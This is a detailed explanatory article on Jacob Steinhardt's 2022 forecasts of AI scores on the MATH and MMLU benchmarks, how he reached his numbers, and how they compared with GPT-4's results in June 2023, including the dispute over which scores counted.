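# Jacob Steinhardt's 2022 forecasts of AI scores on MATH and MMLU for 2023

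## The benchmarks, the forecasting contest and its first-year miss

In July 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, published probability forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on two tests by June 30, 2023. The tests were MATH, a set of high-school competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In 2021 his research group had commissioned a contest that offered forecasters prizes for predicting AI scores up to 2025, and within a year the scores on MATH and MMLU had far exceeded the predictions. The contest also had questions on video recognition and on image recognition under deliberate interference, but Steinhardt's own July 2022 forecasts covered only MATH and MMLU.

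### MATH and MMLU

Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. They usually report accuracy, the percentage of problems a system gets right. The state of the art on a benchmark is the highest score that researchers have reported for any eligible system by a given date.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American mathematics competitions, each graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, with 5,000 set aside for testing. In one sample problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose. Two yellows make one pair and two marbles of different colours make six more, so the answer is 7. In a harder sample, the solver must multiply the real parts of the two complex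 solutions of x² + 2x = i, which gives (1 − √2)/2. A system has to produce the final answer itself and scores only if that answer matches the reference, though 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same, so blind guessing earns almost no points.

Language models (programs that learn to predict text) scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH at the time. The 6.9% came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with extra mathematical training. GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but lacked that training, scored 5.2%. Extrapolating from the slow gain with size, Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to reach 40%, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 had. They concluded that large gains would take new algorithms. They also found that their models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. To compare the models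 with people, they gave six university students 20 of the problems to solve by hand in an hour. The student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The sample is small, but it does show that 50% on MATH would be a respectable score for a student.

MMLU is about half a year older than MATH. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 15,908 four-choice questions, on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. In one mathematics question, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the test-taker must choose whether 42 baps equal 28, 21, 40 or 30 daps. The answer is 40, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps. In a medical question, a patient has low blood calcium after a thyroid operation, and the test-taker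 must choose the blood vessel whose damage explains it.

Random guessing gives 25% on MMLU. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates expert accuracy at about 89.8%, based partly on educated guesses. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 all stayed near 25%, but the largest reached 43.9%, so accuracy jumped at the largest size. UnifiedQA, a smaller model than GPT-3 that had trained on other question-and-answer sets, reached 48.9%.

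Dan Hendrycks is the first author of the MATH and MMLU papers, and Steinhardt is the last. Steinhardt later forecast scores on tests he had helped build.

### What it means to forecast a score

A probability forecast of next year's best score spreads 100% of the probability over the possible scores, which shows how sure the forecaster is in a way that a single number would not. Percentiles describe the spread. The forecaster puts 5% of the probability below the 5th percentile, and thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below the 50th, the median. If someone gives a 5th percentile of 40, a median of 50 and a 95th percentile of 65, they think there is a 90% chance that the result will land between 40 and 65, and that range is their 90% interval.

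A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about nine in ten results fall inside their 90% intervals. One result outside an interval is weak evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated forecaster should expect one in ten to land there. Very wide intervals would contain nearly every result but would be uninformative. Forecasting platforms therefore tend to pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters maximize their expected earnings by reporting exactly what they believe.

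### The contest and its first results

Steinhardt's group ran its contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. It opened in August 2021 and closed to new forecasts at the end of September. The 60 to 70 participants predicted the state of the art on four benchmarks at four dates, June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU there was Something Something v2, a video recognition dataset, and adversarial CIFAR-10, on which a system must classify small pictures correctly even after an attacker has altered them slightly to fool it. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over its four dates, with more money on the later ones. (Two further questions concerned the computing power that different countries and organisations would use.)

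The first date passed on June 30, 2022, and Steinhardt compared the results with the crowd's central predictions and 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | Predicted for June 2022 (%) | Actual (%) | Difference (points) | Crowd's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 | outside |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 | outside |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 | inside |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 | inside |

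If the four questions were independent and the crowd well calibrated, two or more results would fall outside the 90% intervals about 5% of the time. The questions were not really independent, because a good year for language models raises scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the number of misses is weaker evidence of poor calibration than the 5% figure suggests. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence. The crowd had predicted 52% for 2025, and models came within two points of that three years early.

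Steinhardt also pointed out the one benchmark that fell short of the forecast, and found it worrying that capabilities were improving quickly while robustness, a safety property, was improving slowly. This interpretation relies on a single benchmark and a gap of less than four points. The result was somewhat in the tail of the crowd's forecast but still inside its 90% interval.

The 50.3% on MATH belongs to Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced it in *Minerva* on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. Steinhardt heard that the timing was pure coincidence. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best previously published score was 6.9%. If the question had closed one day earlier, the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been about six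 points too high.

The miss was not necessarily an accident of timing. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, a model OpenAI already offered to the public, on MATH, and it scored 19.1%. Existing systems could therefore do much better than the published record indicated. The lesson for forecasters is that published records on a new benchmark can stay flat for a year and then jump, and a narrow distribution around a smooth trend line doesn't allow for that.

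### Poor forecasters or surprising progress?

Steinhardt (2022) discussed what to conclude from the miss, and what not to, in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, an invited talk at a workshop on mathematical reasoning. He had already raised the obvious objection in July that perhaps the forecasters were not very good, or not trying.

The pay was low. Each benchmark's $5,000, split among 60 to 70 people, came to about $80 each, or $20 for each date. The average was lower for 2022, because only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 went to that year. Split over six questions, that was $500 a question, or roughly $8 a person. The participants may also have been experienced in the wrong subjects, since traditional forecasting questions are mostly about geopolitics.

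Hypermind's interface also capped the standard deviation of a forecast, a measure of its spread, so participants who were very unsure could not always express their uncertainty. Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster who posts on the forum LessWrong as elifland, complained about this before the results came in. When he published his contest entries in September 2021, he wrote that the limits seemed arbitrary, varied from question to question and made both his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they ought to be. He also thought that a fixed prize pool discouraged people from sharing their reasoning, since helping a rival could reduce their own winnings.

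Steinhardt granted that all of these concerns were plausible but said progress was still surprising. He first cited Lifland, whom he described as a superforecaster, a generalist with a strong measured track record. Lifland had not complained about the cap on the MATH question for 2022, and the actual score was even more of an outlier under his forecast than under the crowd's.

Lifland replied with some corrections. He was not officially a superforecaster, and the chart Steinhardt had reproduced was for a different question, though the right one was "not really more flattering". On MATH, he had not used the full width that the interface allowed. With a more flexible tool, such as the one on the forecasting site Metaculus, he would probably have put more weight on high scores, but he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he gave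 a 40% chance that freer intervals would have brought the result inside his 90% range, and perhaps the crowd's too. The interface may therefore explain the miss on MMLU, but not the one on MATH. Lifland also found that results had landed in his extreme tails too often on Metaculus, which did not have Hypermind's cap on interval width. This suggests that the cap was not the only problem.

Steinhardt's second piece of evidence was a forecast he bought separately, for around $2,500, from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. He paid a high hourly rate, and the group used a tool that placed no limits on the shape of a distribution. The group forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, meaning that the group had given only a one-in-four chance of a higher score even four years later. This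 answers the complaints about pay and software, but only indirectly. A result at the 75th percentile is not a miss, and the group gave no figure for 2022, so Steinhardt had to infer that 50.3% would have been far out in the tail for that year, though the inference seems safe enough. The two checks are also not fully separate, because Lifland was a member of Samotsvety.

Steinhardt conceded more of the objection in a later online discussion. He wrote that, in retrospect, the Hypermind participants seemed not to be especially good at AI questions or not to have tried hard enough. But he still maintained that strong forecasters interested in AI had also been surprised.

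Lifland's own post-mortem, also from July 2022, is more useful than the argument about pay because in it he identifies errors in his reasoning. He had underestimated how many easy improvements remained to be found once GPT-3 drew many researchers to language models. He had also given too little weight to the base rate, the usual speed of progress on new language benchmarks. Systems had passed the human score on one of them, SuperGLUE, in about a year and a half. The researcher Owain Evans made a similar point in reply to Steinhardt and added the example of LAMBADA, a test on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Evans argued that a low starting score, after only a few attempts with a few models, was a reason to forecast a wide distribution. He also argued that progress in mathematics might be especially jumpy, since mastering basic algebra would bring many problems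 within a model's reach at once. He admitted that he was saying this with hindsight, but evidence for the base rate was already available in 2021. The introduction to the MMLU paper reports that models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE's predecessor, GLUE, within a year, and had roughly matched them on SuperGLUE about a year after its release.

### What Steinhardt had expected

Steinhardt did not claim to have known better than the crowd. When its forecasts came in during August 2021, he wrote that they projected faster progress on both MATH and MMLU than he would have expected. The prediction of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 was "a big update" for him, and the idea that the trend might lead to 80% by 2028 seemed wild. He gave no number of his own, so his error can't be measured, but he had expected slower progress than the crowd did, and the crowd's forecasts were themselves much too low.

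Steinhardt also argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. His evidence for this is thin. He believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and he recalled at least one person telling his group that MATH was a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what models could do. He acknowledged that no researcher had recorded a forecast that could settle the matter, and he invited any who wanted to defend the profession to register predictions for the coming year on Hypermind or in a comment under his post. That same month he "decided to join the fray", as he wrote a year later in *AI forecasting two years in*, and registered his own predictions.

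## What Steinhardt predicted in July 2022, and how he reached his numbers

Steinhardt registered his forecasts on July 17, 2022, less than three weeks after Google announced Minerva. He expected the record on MATH to rise from 50.3% to about 73% by the end of June 2023, and the record on MMLU from 67.5% to about 82%.

| Benchmark | Record in July 2022 (%) | Lower percentiles | Median | Upper percentiles |
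|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.3 | 10th: 55; 33rd: 66 | 73 | 80th: 84; 90th: 90 |
| MMLU | 67.5 | 18th: 74; 25th: 77 | 82 | 75th: 89 |

Steinhardt's forecast for MATH was wide, with 80% of the probability on scores between 55% and 90%. On MMLU, he thought there was a one-in-four chance of a score above 89%, roughly the estimated accuracy of human experts.

Steinhardt's numbers came from a one-hour meeting of his research group. The members listed considerations, looked up figures and wrote down first forecasts, which they then discussed and revised. Steinhardt credited most of the considerations to five people, including Collin Burns, who co-wrote the papers that introduced MATH and MMLU. The meeting resembled the Delphi method, which Steinhardt taught in his forecasting course. In his lecture notes *Combining Forecasts*, he says that team members using this method predict separately,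 discuss, predict again and take the average.

In the same notes, Steinhardt explains how he combines different lines of evidence. His example is whether the memoir *Will* would be among Amazon's three best-selling non-fiction books the following week. He found several groups of comparable books, weighted each according to its size and its similarity to the case, and averaged their success rates. He recommended choosing the weights by intuition and giving less weight to overlapping evidence. He also combined his evidence on MATH by intuition, so nobody can recompute the final percentiles exactly, but most of the inputs are easy to check.

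### The trend on MATH

The record on MATH was 6.9% on March 5, 2021 and 50.3% on June 30, 2022. Steinhardt worked this out as 2.9 points a month, which would give 85% after another year. His monthly rate is slightly too high. The gain was 43.4 points over nearly 16 months, or about 2.7 a month, which gives 83%. (Dividing by 15 months gives his 2.9.)

He didn't expect that pace to last. He looked at a chart of progress on popular benchmarks from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), with each benchmark's first score set at minus one and human performance at zero. Kiela and colleagues used it to argue that models now reach human scores within a few years rather than decades. Steinhardt was more interested in the shape of the curves, many of which showed a huge early gain and then slower ones. On another benchmark he looked at, the score rose from 67% to 86% within two months, then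 took four more months to pass 90%.

Some of the slowdowns were severe, but he thought MATH would slow less because so many easy improvements remained. He guessed that progress would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which gives a forecast of 71%, or 70% with the corrected rate. This guess affects the forecast far more than the arithmetic error does. The forecast would be 64% at 40% of the earlier pace and 78% at 80%.

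The bigger weakness is that the trend has only two points, so the monthly rate depends heavily on when Google announced its result. If Minerva had come out six months earlier, the same method would have given a much steeper trend.

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Steinhardt's second approach was to ask what had made Minerva good and how much more each ingredient could be improved. Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, its general-purpose language model, on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Google's researchers kept the formulas, which programs that collect web text often strip out.

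The researchers tested Minerva by showing it four solved problems before each new one, so that it would write out its reasoning before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. They then used majority voting, which meant sampling many solutions to each problem and taking the most common final answer. Voting helps because mistakes can lead to many different answers, while correct solutions all reach the same one. One sample problem asks where a line parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the y-axis if it passes through (5, 10). The middle-sized version of Minerva worked out that the line was y = 4x − 10 and gave −10, the most common answer among its 256 attempts.

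Lewkowycz and colleagues reported scores at each stage for three sizes of model, so the contribution of each ingredient is fairly clear.

| Parameters | PaLM (%) | After mathematical training (%) | With majority voting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

For the largest model, mathematical training added about 25 points and voting added about 17. Model size mattered less than either. The 62-billion-parameter model with voting beat the largest model without voting by almost ten points.

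### Where further gains might come from

Steinhardt and his group estimated how much each further improvement might add.

| Improvement | Expected gain (points) |
|---|---|
| A better way to choose among solutions than majority voting | 8 easily, up to 25 |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 |
| A better-trained base model | about 4, if anyone paid for it |
| Better chain-of-thought | 3 to 5 easily, possibly 10 |
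| A larger model | about 2, if anyone trained one |

The figure of 25 points for better selection comes from the middle-sized Minerva. On 84.5% of the problems, at least one of its 256 solutions ended in the right answer. Some of those solutions used faulty reasoning, so Lewkowycz and colleagues read a sample by hand and estimated that the model had found a properly reasoned solution to at least 68% of the problems. Majority voting picked the right answer on only 43.4%, about 25 points lower. A perfect selection method could gain those 25 points without any improvement in the model. The gap may be a little larger, because the 43.4% includes some right answers reached by faulty reasoning and the 68% does not.

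The obvious tool was a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions. Steinhardt noted that one had added 20 points to GPT-3's score on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. But he doubted that a reward model would work well on problems as varied as those in MATH, and he wasn't sure that anyone would seriously try within the year. These doubts make it harder to tell where he expected the largest gain on his list to come from. He was more hopeful about calculators, which had added 4 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K. He put the chance that someone would try one at about 50%, provided that at least one industry lab published a paper focused on mathematics.

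Steinhardt estimated the 5 points for more mathematical training by intuition. The largest Minerva had trained on only 26 billion of the 38.5 billion available tokens, so Google could have trained it for longer. New text was harder to find. The group estimated that Minerva had already used most of the relevant scientific papers, and Steinhardt guessed the same about mathematical web pages. The remaining options were textbooks, artificially generated text and better cleaning of the existing data. Lewkowycz and colleagues had already tried the easy option of training the smallest Minerva on MATH's own practice problems, but its score fell slightly, from 14.1% to about 13%.

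The estimate for a better base model relies on a finding from DeepMind, then a separate AI lab under the same parent company as Google. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it learns from, so a lab with a fixed amount of computation must choose between a larger model and more text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best balance, and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. A lab with ten times the computation should therefore make its model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text. Earlier guidance had recommended 5.5 times the size and only 1.8 times the text.

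To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion. They trained it on more than four times as much text, and it did better on nearly every test. By this standard, PaLM was far too large for the amount of text used to train it.

Steinhardt estimated that Chinchilla was about as good as a PaLM-style model four times its size. Increasing Minerva's size from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, a factor of 8.7, had raised its MATH score by 7 points. If each doubling in size adds the same number of points, a fourfold increase would add about 4.5 points, close to his figure of 4.

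This calculation probably understates the benefit. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva had trained on 109 billion tokens of technical text, four times as many as the largest version, so the 7-point gap is between a well-trained small model and an undertrained large one. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt acknowledged another oversight that would also make the estimate too low. He had scaled up the model while holding the data constant, although larger models usually get more data.

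He noted that chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, had raised PaLM's scores by 40 points on GSM8K and by 5 to 25 points on other tasks. The technique was new, and researchers were working on it. They could train a model on worked solutions rather than only showing it a few, or ask it to correct its own mistakes.

Steinhardt concluded that a gain of more than 14 points was easy to imagine, more than 21 fairly plausible and more than 28 possible. He used these gains, which correspond to scores of 64%, 71% and 78%, as the 25th, 50th and 80th percentiles of a forecast that assumed Google or another large organisation would try to improve on Minerva.

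His median of 21 is close to the total of about 23 points if all five items on the list happen and each adds its typical gain. That is fairly optimistic, since he thought two of the five might not happen at all. Adding the gains also assumes that they don't overlap. But if better training teaches a model to solve a problem every time, a better selection method can't improve its results on that problem.

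The group also looked at Minerva's mistakes and estimated that about 30% of them were calculation errors. Minerva got about half of the MATH problems wrong, so calculation errors accounted for around 15 points, which Steinhardt thought would probably be fairly easy to gain.

There are reasons to doubt that. Lewkowycz and colleagues counted the smallest Minerva's errors on 201 problems that the middle-sized model had solved. Calculation errors made up 70 of the 201, or 35%, but the problems that the largest model still failed were harder, as Steinhardt pointed out. Majority voting already removes many random slips, and the largest model could add ten-digit numbers with more than 80% accuracy, so simple arithmetic was probably not its main difficulty.

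### The chance of no progress

All of this assumed that someone would publish a better result. To estimate the chance that nobody would, Steinhardt counted the language models that had achieved broad state-of-the-art performance since the start of 2019. He found six, or about 1.7 a year: GPT-2, GPT-3, UnifiedQA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM.

He then used a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing a given number of events when they occur independently at a steady average rate. If the rate is λ a year, the chance of exactly k events in a year is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, so the chance of none is e^(−λ).

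| Papers in the next year | General language models (1.7 a year) | Mathematics (1.1 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 33% |
| One | 31% | 37% |
| Two | 26% | 20% |
| More than two | 25% | 10% |

Steinhardt guessed the rate of 1.1 for major papers on mathematics by intuition, because it was harder to decide which ones to count. If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of seeing neither would be 18% of 33%, or 6%. He thought a slow year for one would probably be a slow year for the other. He also thought a new language model might not set a record on MATH, because its developers might not test it there or might not use Minerva's methods. He therefore raised the figure to 12%.

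The 12% may be too high, because the papers did not come out at a steady rate. Three of the six came out between December 2021 and April 2022. At a rate of three a year, the chance of no new language model falls from 18% to 5%.

### From 71 to 73

Steinhardt's first combined forecast for MATH had a median of 71, with 55 at the 12th percentile, 63 at the 33rd, 80 at the 80th and 89 at the 90th. The 12th-percentile figure comes from the 12% chance he gave to no real progress, which he defined as a gain of 5 points or less.

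The trend and the list of improvements both pointed to 71%, but they were not independent. Steinhardt had used 60% of the earlier pace for the trend forecast partly because he saw so many easy improvements. The analysis of errors also overlapped with the list, since both included the gains from choosing better among Minerva's solutions. By the rule in his own lecture notes, he should have given these lines of evidence less weight than independent evidence.

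The list alone would have given a slightly lower median. Its median of 71 applied only if a large organisation tried to improve on Minerva, and allowing for a 12% chance of no progress lowers it to about 69. But Steinhardt had underestimated progress before, which gave him a reason to go higher.

He then compared his forecast with the community forecast on Metaculus, where *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) had opened on July 4. The community's median was 74, so he raised his own from 71 to 73. He also raised his 80th percentile from 80 to 84 and lowered the chance of a score below 55 from 12% to 10%. His final MATH forecast was therefore partly based on the Metaculus one. In *Combining Forecasts* he recommends averaging your forecast with other people's in this way, giving more weight to people with better records.

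### The forecast for MMLU

MMLU had a longer record of steady progress than MATH, so Steinhardt relied more on the trend. GPT-3 had scored 43.9% in July 2020, Gopher 60.0% in December 2021 and Chinchilla 67.5% in March 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that Chinchilla had already beaten the 63.4% that forecasters in the Hypermind contest had predicted for June 2023.

The speed of progress on MMLU depended on the period he chose. It was about 2.5 points a month between Gopher and Chinchilla, but less than one a month between GPT-3 and Gopher. He used 1.2 points a month, which matches the rate over the whole period from GPT-3 to Chinchilla. He expected less of a slowdown than on MATH, because researchers had already made many attempts on MMLU and the huge early gains were over. At 75% of the 1.2-point rate, the gain over a year would be 10.8 points.

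He also noticed that the two best models were good at different things. On the 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects that are in STEM, Chinchilla averaged 54.9% and Minerva 75.0% with majority voting. A system as good as Minerva on those 19 subjects and as good as Chinchilla on the other 38 would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, and score 74.2%. No such system existed, and because Google owned Minerva and DeepMind owned Chinchilla, at least one of them would have had to train something new. Steinhardt gave this a probability of about 65%. Without voting, Minerva scored 63.9% on the STEM subjects, and the combination would have added only 3 points.

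Steinhardt adjusted the 74.2% figure in two ways. First, he added 5 points for other improvements, which gave 79.2%. He expected about 3 of those points to come from further progress in science and mathematics, at roughly half the improvement Minerva had brought. He thought calculators, wider use of chain-of-thought, and letting a model look up general knowledge might also help, although he gave only a 20% chance that a major advance in looking up knowledge would appear and be used on MMLU within the year. Second, he added the 10.8 points from the trend instead, which gave 85%.

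He first leaned towards a median of 83, then lowered it to 82 to allow for the 18% chance that no new record-setting language model would appear. Without a new model, he expected the score to stay between 67.5% and 74.2%, so he set his 18th percentile at 74. Extending the trend from 74.2% with no slow-down gives 89%, which he used as his 75th percentile. His forecast was close to the Metaculus forecast, so he made no further adjustment.

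The 85% counts some progress twice. The trend of 1.2 points a month measures how fast the published record had risen from all causes, including labs adopting each other's methods. It therefore already includes the kind of gain a lab would get by combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva. Steinhardt added 6.7 points for that combination and then a full year of the trend.

Earlier records probably lagged behind the best available methods, so the trend already includes the gains from catching up. This weakens one possible defense of his starting point, that the record of 67.5% understated what labs could do because Minerva's results were already public.

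A better argument for a high figure is that Chinchilla's record was three months old, so the trend should have run for 15 months, from the end of March 2022 to the end of June 2023, instead of 12.

| Starting score (%) | Months of trend | At 75% of the earlier pace (%) | With no slow-down (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.2, as Steinhardt calculated | 12 | 85.0 | 88.6 |
| 67.5 | 12 | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| 67.5 | 15 | 81.0 | 85.5 |

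Extending the trend 15 months from the actual record gives 81%, 4 points below Steinhardt's figure. If he had averaged that with 79.2% and made the same small deduction for a year without new models, his median would have been about 79% instead of 82%, and his 75th percentile about 86% instead of 89%.

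## What the scores were on June 30, 2023, and how his reasoning held up

By June 30, 2023, the record was 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's median forecasts were 73% and 82%, so he slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. Both records came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14, 2023 (Epoch AI, *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*).

Steinhardt put the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Linear interpolation, which assumes he spread his probability evenly between his published percentiles, gives nearly the same figures. On MATH, his 33rd percentile was 66 and his 50th was 73. The score of 69.6 is 3.6 points into that 7-point gap, which gives 33 + 17 × 3.6/7, or about 42. On MMLU, his 50th percentile was 82 and his 75th was 89, so the score of 86.4 gives 50 + 25 × 4.4/7, or about 66. The one-point difference on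 MATH probably comes from the smooth curve he had drawn on Metaculus to approximate his forecast.

### How GPT-4 reached 69.6% on MATH

The record MATH score, 69.6%, was almost a by-product of *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023). They were looking for the best way to train a reward model, and that score was the baseline they were trying to beat. OpenAI announced the work on May 31, a month before the deadline, in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023).

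The researchers started with the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text. They trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material, mostly problems, solutions and discussion. Next they had it solve MATH training problems, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained it on those so that it would write one step per line. Finally they sampled 1,860 solutions to each test problem and took the most common answer, which was correct for 69.6% of the problems.

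They then trained two kinds of reward model, one only on whether each solution's final answer was right and the other on about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. If a solution correctly reaches 5x = 6x − 14 and then concludes that x = 7, the first model's training data marks the whole solution as wrong, while the second's marks the last step as the mistake. The second model rates a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct, so ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. The scores below are from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and the percentiles are interpolated from Steinhardt's forecast.

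| Way of choosing the answer | Score on MATH (%) | Percentile of Steinhardt's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.6 | 42nd |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4 | 49th |
| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2 | 64th |

Steinhardt disqualified the higher score, and Metaculus lists 69.6% as the official result. The rules allowed any training that did not use the test set, but Lightman and colleagues had moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training data to get enough problems for their reward models. They tested on the remaining 500.

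The 78.2% result broke the rule's wording more than its purpose, because the researchers had kept the 500 problems out of the reward models' training data. The step-by-step reward model also scored 72.9%, against 61.3% for majority voting, on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams that came out after OpenAI had assembled GPT-4's original training data. 78% is probably the better measure of what AI could do in June 2023.

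The 69.6% may also have benefited from extra training problems. Lightman and colleagues write that they trained the solution-writing model on "MATH training problems", which could mean the original 7,500 or the enlarged set. Steinhardt's ruling assumes the original set.

The exclusion moved the result closer to his median, from 5.2 points above it to 3.4 below. But it would hardly have changed his score under a rule that rewards the probability placed on the actual outcome, because by interpolation he had put about 2.4% probability on each point between 66 and 73, and about 2.7% on each point between 73 and 84.

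Lightman and colleagues chose the 500 test problems at random, so the score has a standard error of √(0.696 × 0.304/500), or about 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 65.6% to 73.6%, or from the 32nd to the 52nd percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. This sample is too small to show whether he was too high or almost exactly right. Lightman and colleagues also warned that some test problems had probably appeared in GPT-4's training text, since people discuss them online. They saw no clear signs of memorization but could not rule out a slightly inflated score.

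### The rules and the dispute over calculators

Steinhardt was both a forecaster and the judge of ambiguous cases on MATH. In his July 2022 post, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, he called this "perhaps a bit sketchy" but expected most cases to be clear. The reward-model score was fairly clear because the rule about the test set was already in writing.

The MMLU question, Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, had a different safeguard. Its rules refer doubtful cases to a leaderboard and exclude models specifically trained on MMLU data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) estimates, from a sample of 1,000 questions, that about 0.6% of MMLU also appeared in GPT-4's training data. Even if GPT-4 got all of those questions right only because it had seen them, its score would fall no lower than 85.8%, still at Steinhardt's 64th percentile.

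The harder question about the rules came up in August 2023, after the deadline, when Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported 84.3% on MATH in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems*. They used a version of GPT-4 that can write a program, run it, read the output and correct its work. It scored 69.7% without special instructions and 73.5% when asked to check its answers with code. They reached 84.3% by sampling 16 solutions to each problem and giving more weight to answers that had passed the check.

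When a reader pointed this out under Steinhardt's review, a commenter who had helped collect MATH's human scores objected that calculators were not allowed. The people who were scored had worked without them, as do contestants in the competitions the problems come from. Some competition answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a program can try them all, which tests the ability to write a short script more than problem solving. Another commenter replied that a language model runs on a computer anyway and could in theory contain its own calculator. The objector answered that exams that ban calculators still allow mental arithmetic.

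The objection doesn't fit the question Steinhardt forecast, though it is a reasonable view of what MATH ought to measure. The objector traced the ban on calculators to an early 2022 comment on a different Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), and conceded that Steinhardt's question might not include it. Steinhardt's written rules don't mention calculators, and he had counted them as a possible source of improvement when he made his forecast. If the 84.3% score had come out before the deadline, there would have been no reason in the written rules to exclude it, and it would have been at about his 80th percentile.

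But Steinhardt had greatly underestimated how much such tools could help. His only figure for calculators was the 4 points they had added to PaLM's score on simpler word problems. Zhou and colleagues put GPT-4 at 42.2% without code, 27.5 points below the version that could run programs. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two versions. But within the code-running version, allowing a single block of code added 6.9 points over none, and unrestricted use added more. Steinhardt had been thinking of arithmetic, but the model could also use a software library that does algebra.

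### How well his reasoning on MATH held up

The simplest part of Steinhardt's method, extrapolating from the trend, was the most accurate. He had guessed that progress on MATH would continue at 60% of its earlier pace, and the actual figure was 59%. The record rose by 19.3 points in the year, or 1.6 a month, compared with about 2.7 a month before. The trend alone had given him 70% or 71%, which was closer to the result than his final median of 73%. Some of this accuracy was luck, because the pace would have been about 85% of the earlier one if the 78.2% score had counted.

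In his 2023 review, Steinhardt also tried to identify the sources of the gain and compare them with the improvements he had listed in advance.

| Source of the gain | Steinhardt's estimate (points) | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better balance of model size and training text | 4 | the same figure he used in 2022 |
| A larger model than Minerva | 5 | a guess at GPT-4's size |
| More training data | 2 | a correction for something he left out in 2022 |
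| Training on the model's own worked solutions | 8 | a similar gain on GSM8K |
| Less mathematical training text | −1 | 1.5 billion tokens, against Minerva's 26 billion |

These figures are his guesses. They add up to 18 points, the gain he gave in the review, but the record rose by 19.3. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or how much computation or data was used to train it, so nobody outside the company could check the first three rows. The first row also can't confirm his forecast, because he reused his own estimate.

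The 8 points for worked solutions are the most doubtful. Steinhardt based them on an experiment in which similar training raised a model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. Lightman and colleagues used the method only to teach GPT-4 a format, not to add new skills. GPT-4 may also have had less to gain, because OpenAI had already included problems from the MATH and GSM8K training sets in GPT-4's original training data. Steinhardt did not mention this in his review.

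The other rows can be checked roughly by comparing GPT-4 with Minerva. With a single attempt at each problem, the largest Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH. Zhou and colleagues list GPT-4 at 42.2%, or 50.4% when prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4 was therefore about 9 to 17 points better before any voting or extra mathematical training by Lightman's group. Steinhardt's estimate for everything except the worked solutions is 10 points, near the bottom of that range. The check is only rough because the prompts differed and the public version of GPT-4 had also been trained on human feedback.

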